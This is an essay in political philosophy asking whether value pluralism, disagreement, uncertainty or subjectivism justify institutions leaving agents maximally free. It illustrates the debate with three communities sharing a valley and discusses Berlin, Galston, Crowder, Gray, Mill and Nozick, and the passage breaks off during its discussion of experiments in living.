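# Maximal freedom under value pluralism: should agents with different standards of value be left free to pursue their own?

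## What would a policy of maximal freedom ask of institutions?

The maximal freedom policy is a proposal in political philosophy that institutions should secure the greatest freedom for all agents to develop value by their own standards, and should impose no standard themselves. Institutions are governments, courts and other bodies that make and enforce rules. An agent is a person or group that pursues ends. An agent's value standard is its criterion for what counts as valuable and how much. For example, one person may judge value by pleasure, another by knowledge, and another by closeness to God.

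The ideal behind the policy is fairly recent. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) found almost no discussion of individual liberty as a conscious political ideal in the ancient world. The nineteenth-century liberals John Stuart Mill and Benjamin Constant wanted, in Berlin's words, "a maximum degree of non-interference", but he thought only a small minority had ever shared this aim. Most people have been ready to give up some freedom for security, status or justice.

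Berlin did not go as far as maximal freedom. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he gave two reasons he considered adequate for controlling people: human beings need other goods besides freedom, such as security, peace and culture, and a person who takes too much freedom deprives others of theirs. The maximal freedom policy accepts only the second reason, so it allows institutions fewer controls. Berlin defended compulsory schooling on the ground that ignorance is worse for people than the restraint. An institution following the policy could not use that defence, because doing so would mean ranking knowledge above ignorance on everyone's behalf. It would have to show that schooling makes agents freer.

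### Three communities in a valley

To see what the policy demands, suppose three communities share a valley with 90 units of land. A pleasure-maximising group believes that only the amount of enjoyment matters, and fills its land with orchards, baths and music. A contemplative order keeps its woods silent for prayer. A community of scholars runs a library and an observatory, and leaves good soil unploughed because rare plants grow there. Each community thinks the others largely waste their land. The pleasure group, for example, thinks the order should have planted orchards instead of keeping silent woods.

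A council makes and enforces the valley's rules. Under the maximal freedom policy, it would leave each community to live by its own standard, stop each from overrunning its neighbours, and protect all three from destruction, without judging which makes the best use of the land. If the councillors instead believed that only pleasure counts, and that the pleasure group gets more of it from each unit of land, they would have a reason to give that group all 90 units.

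### The argument in steps

The case for the policy runs as follows.

1. Agents hold different value standards.
2. No value standard has an authority that all agents accept.
3. Imposing one standard on agents who reject it therefore needs a justification that is missing.
4. Freedom lets each agent develop value by its own standard.
5. An agent must exist in order to develop value by any standard.
6. Hence institutions should maximise the freedom of all agents and protect their existence.

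Hardly anyone disputes that agents differ or that they must exist to do anything. Premise 2 is also modest, since it concerns whether people accept a standard, not whether the standard is true. One of the three communities may be right about value and still fail to persuade its neighbours. The step to premise 3 therefore needs further support, because a true standard might seem enough to justify a rule whether or not the people under the rule accept it. Premise 3 follows only if institutions owe those people something more. Many liberals think they do, because they hold that coercive rules must be justifiable to all reasonable people subject to them, a requirement philosophers call public justification.

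Premise 3 also relies on a presumption in favour of liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) traces this presumption from John Locke, who held that people are naturally free to act without asking anyone's permission, to Mill, who put the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". Without the presumption, the lack of a justification would count as much against leaving agents alone as against imposing on them.

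The conclusion goes further than the premises in two places. First, a council can satisfy premise 3 merely by not imposing a standard, without increasing anyone's freedom, let alone maximising it. Second, existence is only one of the things an agent needs to develop value, along with food, health and some education. Either institutions should protect everything necessary for developing value, which would be a long list, or the argument needs a separate reason for protecting existence.

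"Maximise freedom" may itself be a value standard, and one that some agents reject. The contemplative order, for example, may prize obedience and regard free choice as a distraction. In *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity*, Kukathas (2018) describes a dilemma: forcing such groups to value liberty goes against the spirit of freedom, but leaving them as they are diminishes liberty in a different way. Kukathas favours tolerating them, even where they threaten to undermine a free society.

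### Pluralism, disagreement, uncertainty and subjectivism

People who accept premises 1 and 2 may understand them differently. Some believe there are several real values, some observe only that people disagree about what is valuable, some think nobody can be sure what is valuable, and some think value depends on the valuer. These four views are easy to confuse, and each supports the policy in a different way.

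Value pluralism is the thesis that there are several basic values, which can conflict and which no single measure ranks. Value monism is the thesis that all value reduces to one basic value or can be measured on one scale. Monists can still agree that friendship, music and learning are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that almost everyone accepts that many things have value. The dispute is over whether they have it because of something more basic, such as the pleasure they bring. Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit or ranking by which to trade one against another. Some philosophers use "pluralism" in a weaker sense that leaves open whether values are incommensurable. James Griffin, for example, accepts plural values but denies that they must be incomparable.

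Pluralists often appeal to regret. Someone who makes the right choice can still reasonably regret the option they gave up, which would be strange if the choice had brought them more of the same value. Monists can answer that their view is simpler, and that pluralists need to explain how anyone compares values so different in kind.

Pluralism is a claim about value, not about people, so it would hold even for someone who lived alone. It differs from relativism, the view that nobody can rank value systems against each other. A pluralist can think that pleasure, contemplation and knowledge are all good and that a standard built on cruelty is plainly wrong. In the valley, pluralism supports maximal freedom because a council that gave all the land to the scholars would destroy real goods of pleasure and contemplation, and could not show on any common scale that the gain in knowledge was larger.

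Disagreement is a fact about people, and it is compatible with monism, since there may be one basic value that two of the three communities have failed to recognise. The terms are easy to confuse because Rawls, the American political philosopher, used "reasonable pluralism" to mean the variety of outlooks that people in modern societies hold, which is what this report calls disagreement. Disagreement supports the policy because institutions owe something to people who see things differently. The 2011 version of the *Value Pluralism* entry lists several positions on how far toleration should extend. The boldest is that all value systems are equally true, a more cautious one is that they all deserve toleration whether or not they are true, and the most common is that only reasonable ones deserve it. The maximal freedom policy calls for tolerating all value systems without declaring them equally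 true.

Uncertainty depends on evidence, so it can remain even when everyone agrees. Three communities in full agreement could all be mistaken, and so could the council. A council unsure of its own judgment has a reason to preserve several ways of living, since it may otherwise shut down the best one. Mill's plea for "experiments in living" is an argument of this kind. The strength of this reason depends on how unsure the council ought to be.

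Subjectivists hold that what is valuable for an agent depends on that agent's own desires or experiences. Locke compared the search for the highest good to a dispute over whether apples, plums or nuts taste best, which depends on who is eating. If he was right, then when the pleasure group complains that the order wastes its woods, the group is saying little more than that it doesn't enjoy silence. Each community is then the authority on its own good, and the council has no higher standard to impose.

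Some of the four can hold when others do not. Suppose that everyone in the valley, including the council, became convinced that only pleasure matters. The argument from disagreement would no longer apply, but a pluralist would say that the whole valley was now mistaken. Suppose instead that someone proved that only pleasure matters, but the monks could not follow the proof. Pluralism would be false and the council would no longer be uncertain, yet the disagreement would be as deep as before.

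None of these starting points mentions institutions, so something has to connect them to a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's liberalism entry argues that pluralism, subjectivism and the perfectionist ideal of developing one's own capacities each explain why reasonable people live differently, but that another argument has to link that fact to equal liberty. Berlin thought the argument from plural values to freedom needed few steps.

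### What kind of freedom?

In his lecture, Berlin separates "How far do others interfere with me?", a question about negative freedom, from "Who governs me?", a question about what he called positive freedom. The answers can diverge, since a tolerant despot may leave subjects more room to act than a democracy leaves its citizens.

Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others with what an agent could do. Mere inability does not reduce it. Berlin thought it would be eccentric to call people coerced because they cannot jump more than ten feet in the air. A council that secured negative freedom would mostly keep the communities from obstructing one another, and how much it had to do would depend on what counts as obstruction. Suppose the pleasure group dams the stream to make a bathing lake and unintentionally dries up the scholars' fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's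 *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes rival views of what counts. For the economist Friedrich von Hayek, only intentional obstacles do, so the scholars are worse off but no less free. The philosopher Hillel Steiner counts any action of another agent that makes something physically impossible, so on his view the scholars are now unfree to water their fields.

Freedom can also mean the real ability to act. On this view, a person too poor to join a club is not free to join it, even if no rule keeps them out. A council that understood freedom this way would have to hand out seed and tools, and perhaps medicine. Berlin granted that a peasant may need medicine before personal liberty, but he insisted that medicine is a condition for using freedom, not a kind of freedom. G. A. Cohen and other critics reply that poverty does expose people to interference. If someone without money tries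 to carry a jacket out of a shop, the shopkeeper or the police will intervene.

Autonomy is an agent's capacity to form, examine and revise its own ends and to live by them. It comes close to the wish to be one's own master, which Berlin placed at the root of positive freedom. This wish worried him because people who speak of being slaves to their passions divide the self into a higher part that should rule and a lower part that needs discipline. Rulers who claim to know what the higher self wants can then force people to obey and describe this as setting them free.

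John Christman tries to keep the ideal without the danger by considering only how a desire arose, whatever its object. On his account, a monk is free in the positive sense if he chose obedience knowing of other lives that were really open to him, but not if his elders manipulated him into that choice. A council that promoted autonomy might therefore require each community to show its young members how the other communities live. Elders who objected would lose some negative freedom.

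The argument for the policy could shift between these senses. Premise 3 concerns imposition, so it supports non-interference. Premise 4 concerns developing value, and an agent left alone may still lack the means or self-knowledge to do that. The philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that every statement about freedom has the same form: some agent is free from some constraint to do or become something. A defender of the policy has to specify the agent, the constraint, and what the agent is free to do or become, and keep all three the same from the premises to the conclusion.

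### Total freedom, equal freedom and freedom as a limit

"The greatest freedom for all agents" also leaves open how to weigh one agent's freedom against another's. Suppose freedom could be measured, and each of the three communities in the valley had a score of 10. A proposed rule would open the order's woods to everyone. The pleasure group and the scholars would rise to 16 each, but the order would fall to 2 because it could no longer find silence anywhere. The total would rise from 30 to 34.

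A council that maximises total freedom adopts the rule. It treats freedom much as a utilitarian treats happiness, accepting one agent's loss whenever the others gain more. A council committed to equal freedom rejects it. But equality alone is an odd target, because scores of 2, 2 and 2 also meet it. Berlin observed that when people give up freedom to lessen inequality and nobody else becomes freer as a result, there is less freedom overall, whatever else this may achieve. Rawls's first principle of justice avoids the problem by giving each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have too.

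Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, defended a different structure, in which rights limit what anyone may do rather than being a quantity to increase. He imagined a mob, enraged by a crime, killing and burning its way through part of a town. Officials could calm the mob by punishing someone they know to be innocent. They should do so if their goal is to minimize violations of rights, a view Nozick called "utilitarianism of rights". But if rights are what he called side constraints, officials may not punish the innocent person, even though more violations will follow. He left open whether such constraints give way in a catastrophe.

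Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. A person may accept pain at the dentist's for their own later benefit, but no larger social being exists that gains when one person suffers for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian need not believe in any such being, only that smaller losses are better than larger ones, whoever bears them. Nozick therefore needs the stronger claim that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a loss to another.

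The status of premise 5, on existence, depends on which structure the council adopts. If it maximises total freedom, an agent's existence matters for the freedom it adds, and the council could let the order die out if the others gained enough freedom from its land. Equal freedom forbids this, since the dead have no freedom. Nozick treats the right not to be killed as a model case of a right, and gains to other people do not override it. But his rights are negative, so they would not oblige anyone to feed the order through a bad winter. A council that followed him would also not be maximising anything, so "maximal freedom" would be the wrong name for its policy.

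### Opponents

Perfectionists hold that institutions may promote some ways of life because those ways are better, so a council that knew the contemplative life was best could rightly favour the order. Monists who want to maximise value would have the council identify the one basic value and give the land to whoever produces most of it. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, Rawls object to the phrase "most freedom". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard talk of maximal liberty as shorthand for a list of particular liberties, which people select for the sake of other values.

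## Does the plurality of values give a reason to leave agents free?

Value pluralists hold that there are several real goods, such as pleasure, contemplation and knowledge. Isaiah Berlin, William Galston and Bernard Williams each argued that this plurality supports freedom. *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism* (Berger 2015) argues that pluralism is a claim about the nature of values. The three arguments therefore have to get from a claim about goods to a conclusion about how institutions should treat people.

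### Goods that nobody can rank

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of a person who could be equally successful as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet they do not seem equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and it would be odd for so small a sum to decide between them.

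*Pluralism and Liberalism* (Berlin and Williams 1994) explains that pluralists deny that there is a common unit of value or any other general procedure for settling every conflict between values, such as a rule that justice always comes before loyalty.

Some goods also exclude one another. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)*, imagines a politician who campaigns by day and retreats to a monastery in the evenings. He would probably get the benefits of neither life. A society can't combine all goods either. The courtly virtues of medieval Europe may have been a form of human flourishing, but they required an aristocracy, so nobody can live that life in a modern democracy.

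### Berlin on the need to choose

Berlin's argument comes near the end of his lecture.

1. Human beings pursue several ultimate ends, and these ends conflict.
2. No general rule settles the conflicts, so people must choose, and a choice may sacrifice something of real value.
3. Because people face such choices, the freedom to make them has immense value.
4. Institutions therefore have a weighty reason to protect that freedom.

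Berlin supports the step from conflict to freedom by asking what would happen if people could be sure of reaching a perfect state in which their ends never clashed. He answers that "the necessity and agony of choice would disappear", and that the freedom to choose would lose its central importance. Berlin opens the lecture with a related point, that when people agree about ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means.

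This comparison suggests that freedom to choose would matter less without conflict, but it does not support the stronger claim Berlin needs, that this freedom matters greatly wherever there is conflict. A parent who can save only one of two children faces a terrible conflict of ends, and might well prefer that someone else, or chance, decided.

The need for a choice also doesn't settle who should make it. If a field in the valley can carry either orchards or rare plants, someone has to choose between them, but it could be the landholder, an assembly or the council. Berlin reported that people place immense value on choosing. The monks of the contemplative order may not, and the council could not tell them they were wrong without ranking choice above obedience.

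Berlin denied that individual freedom is the dominant criterion of social action, even in the most liberal societies. Crowder (2015) notes in *Value Pluralism, Diversity and Liberalism* that Berlin seems to have believed in some affinity between pluralism and liberalism without making clear what it was.

The political theorist George Crowder has tried to connect value pluralism to freedom by asking what it takes to choose well. Traditions and standard ethical systems, such as utilitarianism, contain disputed rankings of values. In Crowder (2017), *The Philosophy of History*, he argues that people who must choose among incommensurable goods therefore cope best if they can think flexibly and for themselves, which gives autonomy a special importance. Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, makes the bolder claim that some autonomous decision-making is a condition of valuing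 anything. Pluralists believe that people can tell real values from sham ones, and Weinstock argues that it would be hard to see how they could if their identity fixed their values as their genes fix their height.

Both arguments support autonomy, which can require interference. A council persuaded by Crowder might make every school teach children to compare ways of life, and parents who objected would lose some negative freedom. Crowder must also assume that coping well with a choice means choosing for good reasons of one's own, but a monk may think he copes well by trusting his abbot.

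### Galston on the burden of proof

The American political theorist William Galston starts from the idea that coercion requires justification. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he writes that a key purpose of institutions is to create social space in which individuals and groups can pursue their own visions of what gives life meaning. He holds that there is a presumption in favour of such pursuits, and that the state bears the burden of proof when it restricts them.

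1. No single ranking of the genuine values is correct for everyone.
2. People can therefore reasonably live by different rankings.
3. Coercing people in the name of one ranking requires a justification for imposing it on them.
4. Nobody can justify imposing one ranking on people who reasonably hold another.
5. There is therefore a presumption against coercion, which the state must rebut before it interferes.

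The philosopher Richard Arneson (2009) argues in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism* that incommensurability is no reason for toleration and creates no presumption in favour of liberty. If he is right, there is no point in asking how far such a presumption extends.

Suppose the council has spare land and could build either an observatory or baths. If knowledge and pleasure are incommensurable, neither is the better choice. The lack of a ranking gives no reason either to forbid or to permit a policy that favours scholarship. Even if the council made everyone study astronomy, it would not be mistaken about the value of astronomy.

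Galston might reply that coercion is bad in itself. Compulsory astronomy would bring a good no greater than the goods it displaced, and people would also suffer the coercion, so it should be worse than leaving them free. Raz's example shows why this may not follow. A slightly higher salary does not make the lawyer's career better than the clarinettist's, and in the same way a modest harm need not make compulsory astronomy worse than a life of bathing. Small changes often leave incommensurable goods incommensurable. Coercion would make compulsory astronomy worse only if it were very bad, or bad in a way that other goods cannot offset, and pluralism alone does not show that it is either.

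The claim that nobody can justify imposing a ranking of values also applies to fewer policies than it may seem. A government that requires vaccination during an epidemic need only judge that health matters more than liberty in this case, not that it always does. Berlin and Williams think reasonable people can discuss such judgements, and sometimes agree on them, without any general ranking. If so, pluralists can accept a good deal of coercion as justified. Galston can still say that people who reasonably reject the judgement are owed a justification they could accept, but this is the idea of public justification, which concerns what institutions owe to persons and does not depend on the truth about values.

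Galston understands pluralism broadly. In *What Value Pluralism Means for Legal-Constitutional Orders* (2009), the article to which Arneson was replying, he holds that pluralism implies principles that can guide public policy, as well as value conflicts and hard choices. If a presumption for liberty is one of those principles, the argument is valid, but only because its premises already include its conclusion.

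Many of the people the presumption would protect are not pluralists. Baltzly points out that any diverse society includes many monists, so pluralism has limited appeal as a public philosophy. Weinstock gives the example of the Amish, a religious community that tries hard to keep its members from seeing other ways of life as real options. They seem to live as monists. Pluralists believe that monists are mistaken, and if they also think true beliefs are better than false ones, they should want the Amish to change their minds. This makes pluralism an awkward basis for tolerating the Amish, though it does not justify forcing them to change.

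Galston replies that truth is not a dominant value, and that some genuine goods allow or even require illusion. Weinstock answers that members of such groups care about truth as much as anyone, and would probably be offended to be told otherwise. The valley's council would have the same trouble if it explained its restraint to the monks by saying that closeness to God is one good among several, because they consider that doctrine false.

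### Making room for more values

Leslie Green's review of Galston's earlier book *Liberal Pluralism* quotes Galston's view that liberalism is about "the protection of legitimate diversity". The English philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a direct argument from diversity, which Crowder has developed.

1. There are many genuine values.
2. Anyone who takes pluralism seriously should take all of them seriously, and downgrade one only for a good reason.
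3. Other things being equal, a society is therefore better if people in it can pursue a wider range of values.
4. Liberal institutions let people pursue a wider range than the alternatives do.
5. Pluralists should therefore favour liberal institutions.

Crowder accepts that every political framework limits the goods people can pursue, but he claims that individual rights, together with certain kinds of equality, leave more possibilities open than other arrangements do.

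Neal (2009), in *The Path Between Value Pluralism and Liberal Political Order*, questions this argument at length and connects it with a common "spatial" defence of liberalism, which likens a free society to a larger room that holds everything a smaller one holds and more. If societies were related like that, we could easily compare them without ranking values. For example, a society with pleasure, knowledge and contemplation would offer everything that a society with only pleasure and knowledge did.

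Real societies seldom offer every value that another society does. Suppose an open valley offers pleasure, knowledge, invention and independence, while a closed and hierarchical one offers contemplation, obedience and solidarity. The open valley has four values and the closed one has three, but dividing solidarity into loyalty and mutual care would give them four each. Counting values therefore requires a way to tell them apart. It also gives every value equal weight, which pluralists have no right to assume, and ignores how fully people achieve each one. A valley with a little of everything could have the highest count even if it had no great astronomers or saints.

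Leaving people free can also reduce the diversity of values they pursue. Suppose the council left everyone free and nearly everyone moved to the baths. The observatory and the monastery would close, so someone who wanted as many values as possible to flourish would have a reason to subsidise astronomers or, in an extreme case, to stop them from leaving. Crowder can avoid the worst of this by appealing to the range of values people are able to pursue, not the range they do pursue. But nobody can join a monastery that has closed, so the council would still have a reason to support unpopular ways of life with other people's money.

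Protecting many values does not require protecting every group, either. Weinstock criticises the assumption that each social group embodies its own value or ranking. He could not make the life of a monk in a Shinto temple a real option for himself, but contemplation may be a value that people can realise in many other settings. If the valley's order dissolved and some of its former members meditated at home, the value of contemplation would not be lost. A single, fairly uniform community might also contain many values, such as music, friendship, learning and prayer. The maximal freedom policy protects agents, but the argument from diversity supports protecting an agent only so far as the range of values depends on that agent.

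Neal grants that doubts about the argument from diversity need not affect Crowder's other arguments for liberalism. The diversity argument does give a council some reason to avoid imposing a single way of life, at least where doing so would remove a good without replacing it with something comparable. But Crowder says diversity is not overriding, because always giving it priority would be a form of monism.

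### Gray and the goods of illiberal societies

The British philosopher John Gray argues that pluralism undermines the case for liberalism. Illiberal societies contain real goods, and some goods depend on illiberal institutions, as courtly virtue depended on an aristocracy. If nobody can rank a life of independent choice above a life of settled duty, nobody can show that a society built around choice is better than every society built around duty. Gray concludes that pluralism supports only a *modus vivendi*, a set of terms on which different ways of life can coexist. He thinks liberal institutions are one possible set of terms and not always the most legitimate.

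Gray thinks every regime must meet a universal minimum, which rules out slavery and genocide because they make a worthwhile life impossible. The minimum does not include freedom of the press or of religion, because he thinks people can live well without them. In the valley, Gray's terms might stop the communities from attacking one another while leaving each free to govern its own members strictly. Baltzly agrees that a true pluralist must apparently recognise at least some illiberal political orders as legitimate.

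Galston (1999), in *Value Pluralism and Liberal Political Theory*, accepts part of Gray's criticism. He concludes that it changes how people should understand liberal democracy and requires prudence in reforming illiberal institutions, but does not separate pluralism from liberal democracy.

The liberal also cannot answer Gray merely by appealing to universal values. Crowder considers Jonathan Riley's suggestion that pluralists share a moral minimum which includes basic human rights, such as freedom from slavery and from arbitrary killing. As Crowder says, non-liberal societies can respect these rights too. Values common to all times and places are too general to favour one political system.

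Crowder thinks historical context helps more. Williams held that liberalism makes sense only under modern conditions, and that under those conditions nothing else is legitimate. Crowder finds this incomplete, because Williams does not explain the link between modernity and liberalism in detail or account for the illiberal capitalism of some East Asian states. To strengthen the argument, Crowder draws on the political scientist Christian Welzel, who argues that industry and science freed people from the struggle to survive and led them to value freedom over security and autonomy over authority. On this view, the East Asian model is likely to be temporary.

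Welzel's account, if correct, would explain why so many people now want freedom. It would not show that they are right to rank freedom above security, or that the people who still put security first are wrong. It also makes the case for freedom depend on a prediction. If prosperous societies went on preferring order, Crowder would lose part of his argument, but a defender of maximal freedom would still say that dissidents in those societies should be free.

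### Can a pluralist prefer freedom?

According to Boutland (2017), Gray, Robert Talisse and Matthew Moore argue that attempts to get from pluralism to liberalism end in contradiction, because incommensurable values cannot support any particular value. Berlin's argument relies on choice, and Crowder's relies on diversity and autonomy. If one of these values outranks its rivals, at least some values can be ranked. If it does not, the pluralist has no answer to an opponent who chooses obedience or uniformity instead.

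Crowder himself once raised a similar objection. In 1994 he argued that a pluralist can always ask "why not the illiberal option?", and Berlin and Williams wrote their article in reply. They accuse him of confusing two claims. They think it is obviously true that reason does not require us to put the same value first in every conflict, but obviously false that reason cannot help us decide which value to put first in a particular conflict.

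Crowder, who has since come to agree with Berlin and Williams, illustrates the point with justice and loyalty. A trial judge should put justice first, while a parent watching a child's football match may put loyalty first. Both judgements are reasonable, although no general rule ranks the two values. Berlin and Williams add that adopting a general rule would not make these decisions more rational, since people who disagree about the cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

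This reply defeats the charge of contradiction. A pluralist can give reasons for favouring freedom of speech over public order in Britain today without claiming that freedom always comes first. Liberals need only show that, in a given dispute, the case for freedom is stronger than the case for whatever their opponents would put in its place.

But the maximal freedom policy needs more than that. Under it, the council must secure the greatest freedom for all agents and ignore claims that culture, knowledge or piety would justify a little less. This gives freedom priority over every other good, and pluralists reject general rules of that kind. Berlin and Williams say that liberals who assert the overriding importance of a value such as autonomy may "begin to be in trouble with pluralism", and that the connections between pluralism and tolerance are by no means simple. So someone who accepts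 value pluralism has a reason to doubt the policy, at least when its defenders present it as a principle about what matters most.

A defender could instead recommend the policy as a practical rule. Berlin and Williams accept that simple, public rules are sometimes better than individual judgement, especially in public policy. If councils tend to abuse the power to weigh values, a rule that forbids them to weigh anything except freedom might have the best results. But this argument would depend on evidence about how councils behave, and it could be a good one even if monism were true.

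A pluralist might also answer the charge of contradiction by distinguishing personal values from political ones. People could then weigh career against family without any common ranking, while their institutions followed settled liberal principles. But this reply needs a separate argument that political values are easier to rank than personal ones. Conflicts between liberty, equality and security are political, and pluralists often cite them as examples of values that have no common ranking.

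### Interference as a wrong

Strong value pluralists, who stay closest to Berlin, conclude instead from the absence of a general rule that interfering with someone's negative freedom is always a wrong, even when it is the right thing to do. When values conflict, the overridden reason still counts, and people who acted rightly should regret what they did. On this view, police who stop an extremist from attacking a crowd wrong him by restricting his freedom, but they are justified in doing so.

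Galston and Crowder count as weak pluralists by this standard, because each uses a general rule to settle some conflicts in advance. For Galston, the only liberty worth valuing is the liberty to act within the rights of others, so the extremist who is restrained loses nothing of value. For Crowder, a person is truly free only when acting on desires that are authentically their own. Strong pluralists object that both writers use a definition to deny a loss of freedom. Berlin feared this move because it lets a government coerce people and deny that it has taken anything from them.

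Strong pluralism is useful because it makes institutions justify their restrictions on freedom. A council that forces a sick man to take medicine cannot excuse itself by claiming that he was never free to refuse. It must admit that restricting his freedom is a wrong and show that something outweighs it. This demand is much weaker than maximal freedom, because the council may restrict freedom whenever its other reasons are strong enough, and there is no rule for how strong they must be. Berlin thought that every law is a fetter, so even a sensible speed limit involves a wrong of this kind.

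Strong pluralism also assumes that negative freedom is a value regardless of what people do with it. Someone who thinks the freedom to attack a crowd has no worth will see nothing to regret in removing it. We can't tell whether this freedom is a value just from the claim that there are many values with no ranking among them.

### From "no standard is correct" to toleration

Subjectivism, the view that no standard of value is correct, does not provide an easier argument for tolerating everybody. The argument would be that the council has no business imposing a standard if none is correct, so it should tolerate everybody. But "everybody should be tolerated" is itself a standard for judging conduct, so if no standard is correct, this one is not correct either, and a council that ignores it makes no mistake.

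Making standards relative to communities does not give a reason to leave agents free. A fourth community in the valley might prize conquest, and by its own standard it ought to take its neighbours' land. A relativist who says that each community's standard is right for that community must say that conquest is right for the conquerors, and has no higher standard by which to defend the victims.

Subjectivists can remove one justification for coercion. The council can no longer justify closing the monastery by saying that the monks were wrong about value. But that doesn't give the council a reason to keep it open. The councillors might simply want the building, and if no standard is correct, there is no correct standard by which to condemn them.

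A narrower subjectivism supports freedom better. Someone may hold that what is good *for a person* depends on that person's desires, as Locke thought about the choice between apples and plums, and also that everyone's good matters equally. The second claim is a moral principle that applies to everybody, whatever they want. Together, the two claims give the council a reason to let people follow their own tastes, since people usually know their own tastes best. But the monks' protection from a council with no interest in their good comes from the universal principle.

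Some readers of Berlin think he saw the link between pluralism and freedom as mainly psychological. People who believe there are many values may become more imaginative and more open to unfamiliar lives, and so less inclined to persecute. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the effects of a belief, and evidence could refute it. People might equally conclude that since no choice is best, it hardly matters which one the government makes for them.

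### The premise that is missing

All these arguments need a premise about how to treat people. One candidate is respect for persons, the principle that people who can direct their own lives are entitled to a say in how they live. Spisiak (2023) argues that Berlin's political philosophy rests on a resolve to treat persons as individuals and as capable of choice, and calls this position liberal humanism. If Spisiak is right, Berlin already had the premise, but it did not come from pluralism.

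The argument becomes much stronger if we add a principle of respect for persons. The scholar's life and the monk's life are both good, and neither is better. A monk who can choose is entitled to a say in which of them he leads, and the council overrides his choice if it forces him into the observatory. Given pluralism, the council also cannot justify forcing him by saying that it gave him a better life. But respect for persons would count against forcing him even if the scholar's life were better, so a monist can accept the principle too.

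The other candidate is the liberal presumption that interference needs a justification while leaving people alone does not. If nobody can rank the two lives, this presumption means that the council cannot justify moving the monk merely by appealing to the merits of astronomy. It repairs Galston's argument and answers Arneson by supplying the reason for toleration that incommensurability could not. But someone who thinks a council should be as ready to promote good lives as to prevent violence may reject the presumption and ask why leaving people alone should be the default.

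Neither premise yields *maximal* freedom without further argument. Respect for persons is compatible with taxing the monks to pay for a hospital, and a presumption can be rebutted. Each premise also protects people whom pluralism does not. Pluralists believe that some standards are bad, so a person who devotes a harmless life to something worthless, such as collecting old receipts, cannot claim to be realising a value that the council cannot rank. If the council should leave the collector alone, it is because of what it owes the collector, not because of the value of the receipts.

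## Do disagreement and uncertainty give a better reason?

Uncertainty and disagreement may support a case for freedom even if value pluralism is false, because monists can also doubt their own judgement and live among people who disagree with them. Mill and Hayek based such a case on how little anyone knows, and Rawls based one on continuing disagreement among reasonable people.

### Mill on fallibility

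Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, began with opinions. He argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute, which he called an assumption of infallibility. People make this assumption when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not merely when they feel sure.

Mill raised an objection to this himself. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People have to act on their best judgement, so it seems that a council convinced that the baths corrupt the valley may close them. Mill replied that we can rely on an opinion only because others have been free to refute it and have failed. Human judgement deserves trust because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, so an authority that prevents this correction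 loses its grounds for confidence in its own judgement.

This is a strong argument for free speech, but the maximal freedom policy also covers ways of living. The council could close the baths and let everyone argue for reopening them. To object, Mill has to claim that discussion alone cannot show what a life is like. He thought the worth of different ways of life "should be proved practically", at least where they do not harm others. If the council closes the baths, its critics lose the evidence they need to prove it wrong.

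Mill gave three reasons for not simply following custom. First, earlier generations may have had too little experience or misinterpreted it. Second, even if they interpreted it correctly, a life that suited them may not suit someone else, just as boots fit a man only if they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. Third, people develop their judgement and character only by making choices. This third reason depends on a view about what makes a human life good rather than on ignorance, and the monks of the contemplative order reject that view. Mill knew that some people would, since he attacked the Calvinist doctrine that all human good lies in obedience. A council that relied on this reason would be applying Mill's value standard to the monks.

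The reasons that do concern ignorance get weaker as evidence accumulates. Mill imagined opponents who want to forbid only what people have tried and condemned since the beginning of the world. He answered that no public has ever limited itself to that. When a majority interferes with conduct that affects only the person who does it, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly", because it judges by its own tastes. He pointed to the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power. But a few examples cannot establish the odds, and a health authority that banned only known poisons might be right much more often than the Puritans were.

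Fallibility also comes in degrees, so it seems to support a presumption in favour of liberty rather than the absolute principle that Mill defended. Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, agrees that Mill's principle does not fit standard utilitarian reasoning, and proposes counting free actions among the outcomes, along with their later consequences. This may be faithful to Mill, but it gives free action a value of its own, and an argument from fallibility was meant to work without that assumption.

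### Experiments in living

Mill thought that even people with no wish for freedom benefit when others have it, because they might learn from them. He admitted that few experiments in living would improve on established practice. But he held that those few keep human life from becoming "a stagnant pool", and that people also learn from failures, since they can see the consequences of a reckless life. In the valley, the scholars might learn from the monks that a silent morning helps them think.

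His historical evidence was poor. He credited Europe's progress entirely to its variety of characters and cultures, and contrasted Europe with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years. Even if he had been right about China, the two places differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of freedom.

*Social experimentation in an unjust world* also defends experiments as a way to find out which goals are worth pursuing and how to reach them. But it notes that experiments may yield no relevant information or carry unacceptable risks, and that people may not try the informative ones or put the results to good use. Even if the monks are serene, for example, the valley may not learn whether their way of life made them so, because serene people may be the ones who join.

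A council that cared only about learning could solve that problem by assigning newborn children to communities by lot. The value of learning therefore supports freedom only where free choice is a good way to learn. Mill could reply that an assigned life differs from a chosen one, so the lottery would not test the lives people choose. That reply is plausible for practices such as a vow of obedience, but less plausible for practices such as a daily bath.

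### Who judges the results?

An experiment also needs a measure of success, and each community would use a different one. The pleasure group would look at enjoyment, the scholars would look at discoveries, and the order would look at closeness to God. A reader commenting on Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) objected that trial and error can show how to reach a goal but not what the goal should be.

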